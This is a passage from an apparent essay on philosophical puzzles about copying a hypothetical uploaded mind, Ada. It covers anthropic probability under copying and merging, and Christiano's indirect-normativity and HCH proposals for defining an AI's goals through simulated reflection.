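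Ada could also deny that extra copies of the same experience add any weight. Yudkowsky doubts that this helps, because each copy could see a slightly different detail and forget it before merging. More drastically, she could deny that there is any fact about which later person she will be, which would leave her nothing to expect. Yudkowsky notes that she would then have no more selfish reason to avoid jumping off a cliff than to stop a stranger from jumping. He adds that quantum mechanics avoids the problem, because splitting and merging branches leaves their total weight unchanged, but he doesn't know how to apply a similar rule to computers.

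Other readers separate what Ada should expect before the draw from what an instance should believe on waking. Before the draw, her chance of winning is 10%. An instance who has woken but hasn't yet looked at the screen might reasonably say 91%, because most instances in her position are winners. Over many lotteries, 91% of bets on winning pay off if every instance makes her own bet, but only 10% do if all the instances in a lottery share one. On this view, Ada can't change her luck, and the 91% is right only for somebody who doesn't yet exist when she buys the ticket. This seems the most natural answer, though it leaves open which of the winners, if any, she will become.

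Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, objects to the counting itself. He argues that a complete list of facts about the world, including how many copies there are, need not determine what anyone should expect to experience next. In his opening story, a dying patient asks whether he will really wake up in a computer simulation. The doctor replies that there is a human being now and will be a running computer later, and that there is nothing more to know. Müller sides with the patient and thinks the question needs its own theory. His theory implies that you should never bet on being a brain that formed by chance from drifting particles, however many such brains the universe contains.

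Wei Dai, commenting on *The Anthropic Trilemma*, says he spent years trying to make probabilities of future experience work before concluding that beings who can copy and merge themselves shouldn't use them to make decisions. Instead, they should choose the rule that gives the best results overall, without asking which instance they are. He admits that this is hard to reconcile with what people actually want. If Ada expects somebody to torture her in an hour, should she first make as many untortured copies as possible, so that she is less likely to be the victim? *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* makes a similar change by considering what an upload would give up to benefit her copies. Ada might refuse to give up one chocolate bar now so that each of 90 winners can have two, because there is only a 10% chance that anyone gets them. If she values every copy's chocolate as much as her own,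 the same offer is worth 18 bars to her, even though the chance of winning is still 10%.

People disagree about how to count copies even without a lottery. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Anthropic Trilemma* discusses somebody who is copied 99 times, one copy at a time. If he has a 50% chance of remaining the original at each step, his chance of being the original at the end is 0.5⁹⁹, or practically zero. If he counts all 100 people equally, it is 1%. The two methods first give different answers after two copies, when the first gives 25% and the second 33%.

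Ada needs control over copying only for the claim that she can influence her luck, and a single instruction arranged in advance would give her enough control. If the operator made the copies on a whim and explained the scheme to her afterwards, a waking instance would find it just as hard to decide what to believe.

### Thinking with copies

Karnofsky also imagines uploads sending copies away to study a question such as "What do I want in life?" and report back. Paul Christiano has proposed two much larger schemes of this sort to describe goals for a powerful artificial intelligence. He presented the earlier one in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for specifying values by a procedure that would discover them, instead of listing them. According to the summary in *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, we write down a mathematical model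 of one person's brain and an environment in which that person can spend centuries reflecting on what is good. The machine's goal is then whatever the person would conclude.

Nobody has to run the model. The summary compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰", which is exact although no computer could count them. Assuming unlimited computing power allows the definition to ignore limits on time and money, but the machine still has to estimate the answer as well as it can. This works well for primes, because a theorem shows that roughly one in 9 × 10²⁹ of the numbers in that range is prime. There is no such theorem about what a person would think after centuries. A real attempt with an early upload would give her perhaps 200 years, which would take 40 years at a speed factor of 5 and cost $7 billion to $28 billion, and she might well have gone mad by then.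 Christiano himself considered the scheme the first precise goal he knew of that wasn't obviously terrible, but not an adequate way to control an artificial intelligence.

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) describes a later scheme that doesn't require anyone to think for centuries. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he had the machine. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano thought this was the best available definition of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems.

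One commenter asked how the process ever stops, since nobody ever works out an answer if Hugh passes every question on unchanged. Another answered that Hugh should pass on only smaller questions. Asked to prove a theorem, he might see that it would follow from three simpler results and ask for a proof of each. The copies who receive those questions divide them further, until somebody gets one he can answer alone. If Hugh doesn't do this, the definition may not determine a single answer. For example, if he asks the machine the original question and repeats its answer, "yes" and "no" both fit the definition, as they did for the suggestible Ada. Christiano agrees that such cases can have many solutions, and that somebody would have to rule out the bad ones.

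A fixed depth removes this difficulty. The copies at the bottom have no machine and must answer for themselves, and all the answers above depend on theirs. A commenter proposed ten levels, with one day of thinking and ten questions for each person. That makes about 1.1 billion copies of Hugh, who together think for three million years. Christiano guessed that such a tree could get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, provided that the copies could also refer one another to earlier work. The commenter doubted this because one day isn't long enough to become fluent even in calculus. Each copy starts from the same saved state, so anything it learns is lost unless it writes it in its answer. Hugh could study calculus for a year before anyone saves his state, but he would have to know beforehand what the copies will need.

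For some purposes, other people could replace the copies. Teams of mathematicians already divide proofs in this way, and would probably do better than a billion Hughs because their members know different things. Copies matter more when the question is what Hugh himself would want after careful thought, since other people would bring their own values to it. Christiano also describes versions in which a program predicts what Hugh would say after consulting the same program. These versions don't require an upload, but they can't be more capable than the program.

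Ada could afford a very small tree. If it had three levels, and each instance above the bottom level put questions to three others, 13 instances would think about the job offer. One might consider the salary and ask three others about rent, savings and the chance of a rise. If each works for eight hours and the operator pauses every instance while it waits for answers, one set of chips can finish in about 21 hours, at a cost of $0.4 million to $1.7 million. The instances would not grow tired of the question, and a mistake by one needn't affect the others. But Ada could use the same 21 hours of computer time to think for 104 hours on her own, and she would remember all of it.
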